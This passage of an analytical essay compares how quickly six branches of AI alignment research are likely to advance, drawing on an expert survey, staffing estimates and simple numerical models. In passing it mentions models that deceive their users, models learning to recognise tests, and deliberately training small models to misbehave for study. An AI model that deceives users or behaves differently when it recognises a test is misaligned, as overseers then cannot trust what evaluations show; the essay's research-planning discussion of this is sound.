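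Within interpretability, the experts favored checking whether existing methods work over finding more features and circuits. That preference looks well judged, since the Google DeepMind team reported its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in the same month the survey closed, but it reflects the answers of at most eight people.

Oversight research shows a similar split. Monitoring what AI agents do ranked fourth, while the older proposals for supervising systems that people can't easily check ranked between 32nd and 69th. The lowest-ranked of these, training models on feedback from other AI systems, scored only 2.8 for tractability. That score doesn't mean the work is advancing slowly, because Arb Research lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among the funders of closely related work, and another $10 million may add little to what large companies already spend.

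### Researchers and money

Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 full-time workers are reverse-engineering networks, and more than 100 each are testing capabilities, attacking models, and building safeguards around models in use. These estimates are rough, since its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and they can't be added up because the same person may appear under several headings.

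Far fewer people work on scalable oversight and theory. Between 2 and 20 work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Most theoretical agendas have ten people or fewer, and one, an attempt at a mathematical theory of learning agents, has three. Arb Research gives no figure for debate or for agent foundations itself. It says it mostly captures work that people can already write a paper about, so it probably misses some early theoretical work.

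An extra $10 million would expand the small branches proportionally far more than the large ones. At $200,000 per researcher per year, it would pay for 25 people for two years. Those 25 people would add at most 5% to the 500 or more who refine models after their initial training. Arb Research thinks the field grows by about 20% a year, so this group would probably add 25 people in about three months anyway. Adding 25 people to the three-person theory agenda would make it more than nine times as large.

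If each doubling of effort brought the same progress in every branch, the experts should therefore have ranked theory first for tractability, but they ranked it last. They may think that doubling the effort would advance theory much less than other branches, or they may doubt that theorists could find 25 suitable people to hire. Some may not have considered how small these groups are.

Funding is harder to compare than staff numbers, because Arb Research doesn't collect funding totals and companies pay for much of the work themselves. Arb Research mentions budgets in the "tens of millions" for evaluations and attacks on models, both at companies and at independent organisations. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy made grants worth $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks. In 2025 it planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of about $1.9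 million each. The grants for agent tests, a single kind of evaluation, were about 13 times that average.

### Whether researchers stack

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claims that alignment researchers don't "stack". If he is right, an agenda may gain little from new staff, because the people best able to advance it would rather pursue their own ideas.

Arb Research's list of theoretical work includes separate agendas on systems that modify themselves, on how minds form concepts and on whether an AI system would accept correction, each with ten people or fewer. In a passage that Arb Research quotes, Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, says that over a decade he saw research partners drift apart until some "deep disagreement in matters of taste" led them to pursue different work. But he adds that this changed one spring, when he and his usual colleagues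 seemed to have "arrived at a shared space". One person's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that these splits may not be permanent.

Trying separate approaches is still useful when nobody knows which will be quick, as one reply to Soares pointed out. His claim is also much less convincing for branches whose results add up. One team can write a test for hacking while another independently writes a test for dangerous biology, and both tests are useful. If a set of tests takes 40 person-years to write, 8 people need 5 years and 16 people need two and a half. But if 16 theorists each have an idea that takes one person 40 years to work out, each of them still needs 40 years. Headcount is therefore a reasonable guide to progress in evaluations but a poor one in agent foundations, so the small number of theorists is not strong evidence that theory will be slow.

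### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, classifies problems as legible or illegible to decision-makers. Company leaders and policymakers understand a legible problem and can tell that it is unsolved, so they are unlikely to allow a system's release until someone fixes it. An illegible problem is obscure or hard to understand, so they may allow the release anyway.

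Attacks on chatbots are easy to see because anyone can post an embarrassing example. It is much harder to judge whether an AI system reasons well about ethics, since people disagree about what good reasoning would look like.

Some older ratings suggest that an area's appeal to machine learning researchers affects its staffing. A few years before the survey, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and a co-author rated several research areas for neglect. They gave the top mark to honest AI, which tries to make models say only what they hold to be true, but expected it to become less neglected soon because it was easy to interest machine learning researchers in the idea. By 2025, Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 people worked full-time on lie detectors alone. Hendrycks and his co-author gave the same mark to building AI systems that can do research in moral philosophy, and described the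 existing work as "Nothing." Arb Research's review has no separate entry for that area.

Dai also argues that work on legible problems can do harm. If developers are delaying a release until a legible problem is fixed, fixing it brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible problems.

This depends on how developers decide when to release a system, which alignment researchers had already debated. One side thought reliability matters so much that developers in effect wait for it to reach a fixed level, while the other thought developers weigh several qualities together. Suppose a system's reliability starts at 50 and rises by 10 points a year, and research on legible problems can double that pace. If the developer releases the system when reliability reaches 90, the research moves the release from year 4 to year 2 without making the released system more reliable.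 Now suppose usefulness starts at 40 and also rises by 10 points a year, and the developer waits until the two scores add up to 150. The research then moves the release from year 3 to year 2, but raises reliability at release from 80 to 90. People working on illegible problems therefore have less time under both rules, but under the second rule the released system is also safer.

Researchers can also make a problem easier to recognize and study, for example by deliberately training a small model to misbehave and publishing what it does. This kind of work ranked 22nd in the survey, where 14 people rated it. It helps only with problems that somebody has already thought of. One respondent similarly warned that in evaluations, testers may find the abilities they suspect but will have much more trouble finding those they don't.

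### Comparing the six branches

The table below rates each branch on five factors that have affected how quickly other fields progressed. A "high" rating always favours quick progress, so the third column rates independence from other advances. Asterisks mark entries based mainly on judgement.

| Branch | Speed of feedback | Freedom to choose questions | Independence from other advances | Commercial demand | Ease of automation |
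|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | High* | Medium* | High* | High | Medium* |
| Robustness | High* | Low* | High* | High | High* |
| Training-based alignment | High | Medium* | Medium | High | High |
| Interpretability | Medium | High* | Medium* | Medium* | Medium* |
| Scalable oversight | Medium* | Low* | Low* | Medium* | Medium* |
| Agent foundations | Low | Medium* | High* | Low | Medium |

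Branches of research that get feedback quickly are likely to advance sooner. In Anthropic's tests of automated research, an AI agent could try out a training method in about half an hour. Researchers who attack or test a model usually learn the result just as quickly. Interpretability experiments are fast too, but researchers have no agreed way to score an explanation, so they may take months to learn that a tool isn't useful. Debate gives quick results only when the organisers know the answers, but people want to use it on questions nobody can answer yet. Theorists can check a proof, but they may argue for years about whether its definitions describe real AI systems.

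A branch of alignment research is likely to advance sooner if its researchers can choose easier problems. Interpretability researchers can study whichever behaviour is easiest to explain. Evaluators and trainers can also start with easier problems, but they have less choice because companies and governments decide which dangers and failures matter most. Theorists can choose which theorems to work on, but they can't do without the concept of an agent. In robustness research, the attacker chooses the problem, so a defence that stops nine attacks out of ten fails against someone who can try all ten. Researchers in scalable oversight can't settle for easier tasks because their methods have to work on tasks that people can't check.

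Some branches of alignment research depend less than others on advances elsewhere. Researchers who evaluate or attack models can work on whatever models exist, and theorists need little besides time to think. Researchers who develop training methods need good evaluations, because methods developed on a single benchmark may not generalise and a gain in capability can look like a gain in safety. Interpretability researchers need access to strong models and may also need a better idea of what units to look for. Research on debate needs debaters more capable than their judge and trustworthy tests of whether the judge reached the right answer.

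**Commercial demand.** According to Arb Research, most of the industry funds training-based alignment, and most of the big companies fund safeguards. Funders of capability evaluations include Google, Microsoft and several governments. Large companies have interpretability teams, but demand could fall if the work doesn't lead to safer systems. Google and a few others support debate. Arb Research names no funder for agent foundations, and the three-person learning theory agenda relies on charities and public bodies.

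**Ease of automation.** AI agents have already found training methods that reduce known failures. They should be equally good at searching for attacks, because it is easy to check whether an attack works. Agents can also run audits, but people still have to decide whether an audit measures the right thing. In interpretability, agents can label a network's parts more easily than they can judge whether the labels explain anything. In scalable oversight, they can run thousands of debates, but people have to choose questions that resemble the hard cases. In agent foundations, AI systems can prove theorems but are less useful for choosing definitions.

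Evaluations, robustness and training-based alignment all score 8 out of 10 if "high" counts for 2 points, "medium" for 1 and "low" for 0. Interpretability scores 6, agent foundations 4 and scalable oversight 3. Interpretability would overtake evaluations only if freedom to choose questions counted more than three times as much as each of the other criteria. The order of the last two branches is much less secure, because they would tie if speed of feedback counted double.

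The record of robustness research suggests that these criteria are incomplete. Hendrycks and his co-author noted that no model had matched human robustness even on MNIST, a very simple set of handwritten digits, and that Tesla had not solved the problem with petabytes of data. Defenders get quick feedback, but so do attackers, who use it to find the next weakness. In the survey, four people rated the tractability of defending models against small, deliberate changes to their inputs at only 3.0 on average.

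The most likely order, on this evidence, is evaluations first, then training methods for failures that people can already measure, then interpretability and robustness, which are nearly tied, and finally scalable oversight and agent foundations. The first-place ranking of evaluations is much more certain than the other rankings because both the survey and the criteria support it. That ranking refers to measured progress, since evaluators may produce many good tests long before they agree on a theory of what the tests measure.

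### The case for a different order

The criteria describe an ordinary year's work, but theorists may make most of their progress in a single year. Quantum computing had produced little for nine years when Shor found his algorithm. One person might reach a similar insight about agents without better evaluations or a commercial sponsor.

Even a small yearly chance of a theoretical insight could change which branch is likely to advance first. Suppose that interpretability researchers will reach some goal after 15 years of steady work, and that theorists have a 5% chance each year of an insight that achieves their own goal. The theorists then have a 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, chance of finishing first. If their yearly chance is 2%, this falls to about 26%. Nobody can tell from the history of agent foundations which yearly chance is closer to the truth, or whether both are far too high.

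Some experts seem to expect quick progress in theory. Twelve people rated work on building AI systems whose safety can be proved, and they disagreed more than the raters of any other area. Their tractability ratings averaged 3.33 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so many of the ratings must have been near one extreme or the other. If the optimists are right, the average is far too low.

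However, turning an insight into a working method can take decades. More than thirty years after Shor's algorithm was published, engineers have yet to build a quantum computer that can break the codes it threatens. Researchers would also have to apply a theorem about ideal agents to neural networks, whose inner workings nobody designed, and that step would probably depend on interpretability.

Another advantage of theory is that its results last. A test result describes one model, and a test may stop working once models learn to recognise it, but a theorem stays true. Suppose evaluators produce 20 useful results per generation of models, and half of their results still hold in the next. By the earlier formula, their stock of valid results levels off at 40. If theorists produce only 2 results per generation but 98% survive, their stock would eventually reach 100. They would overtake the evaluators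 after 26 generations, or 13 years if companies release a new generation every six months. A forecaster looking at the next three years should still expect evaluators to be ahead.

One could also rank interpretability first if advancing means producing results that impress outsiders, as the Jacobian lens did in 2026. By that standard, it could come ahead of evaluations, which often succeed by finding problems with a model.

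### Why the first branch to advance may not be the most needed

An evaluation can show that a model deceives its users, but it can't stop the deception. If evaluation research advances quickly and other alignment research doesn't, developers will have an accurate list of problems they can't fix. The list would still be useful, since it might persuade them to delay a release.

Experts in the survey rated several areas as important but hard to advance with $10 million. The largest gap between importance and tractability was for controlling access to a model's parameters, which four respondents gave average scores of 4.75 and 2.75. Finding out what a model knows but doesn't say scored 4.25 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues suggest funding evaluations, oversight tools and multi-agent tests within two years, and larger security programmes over two to five years. But if the security work takes longest,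 waiting two years to start it would delay its completion by two years.

The survey's definition of importance may also differ from a planner's. An accident that costs $10 billion and human extinction both count as severe harm. Someone who worries mainly about extinction could reasonably give more weight to theory or scalable oversight than the average respondent did.

How much the slow branches matter depends on whether developers need every branch before they release a system. Suppose a company can't release a system safely without good evaluations (ready in 2028), good training methods (2030), and a way to oversee work that people can't check (2036). Funding that speeds up oversight by a year moves the safe release date to 2035, but speeding up evaluations by a year doesn't change it. If the company releases the system in 2030 regardless, better evaluations may help it most, because oversight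 won't be ready in time whichever branch gets the money.
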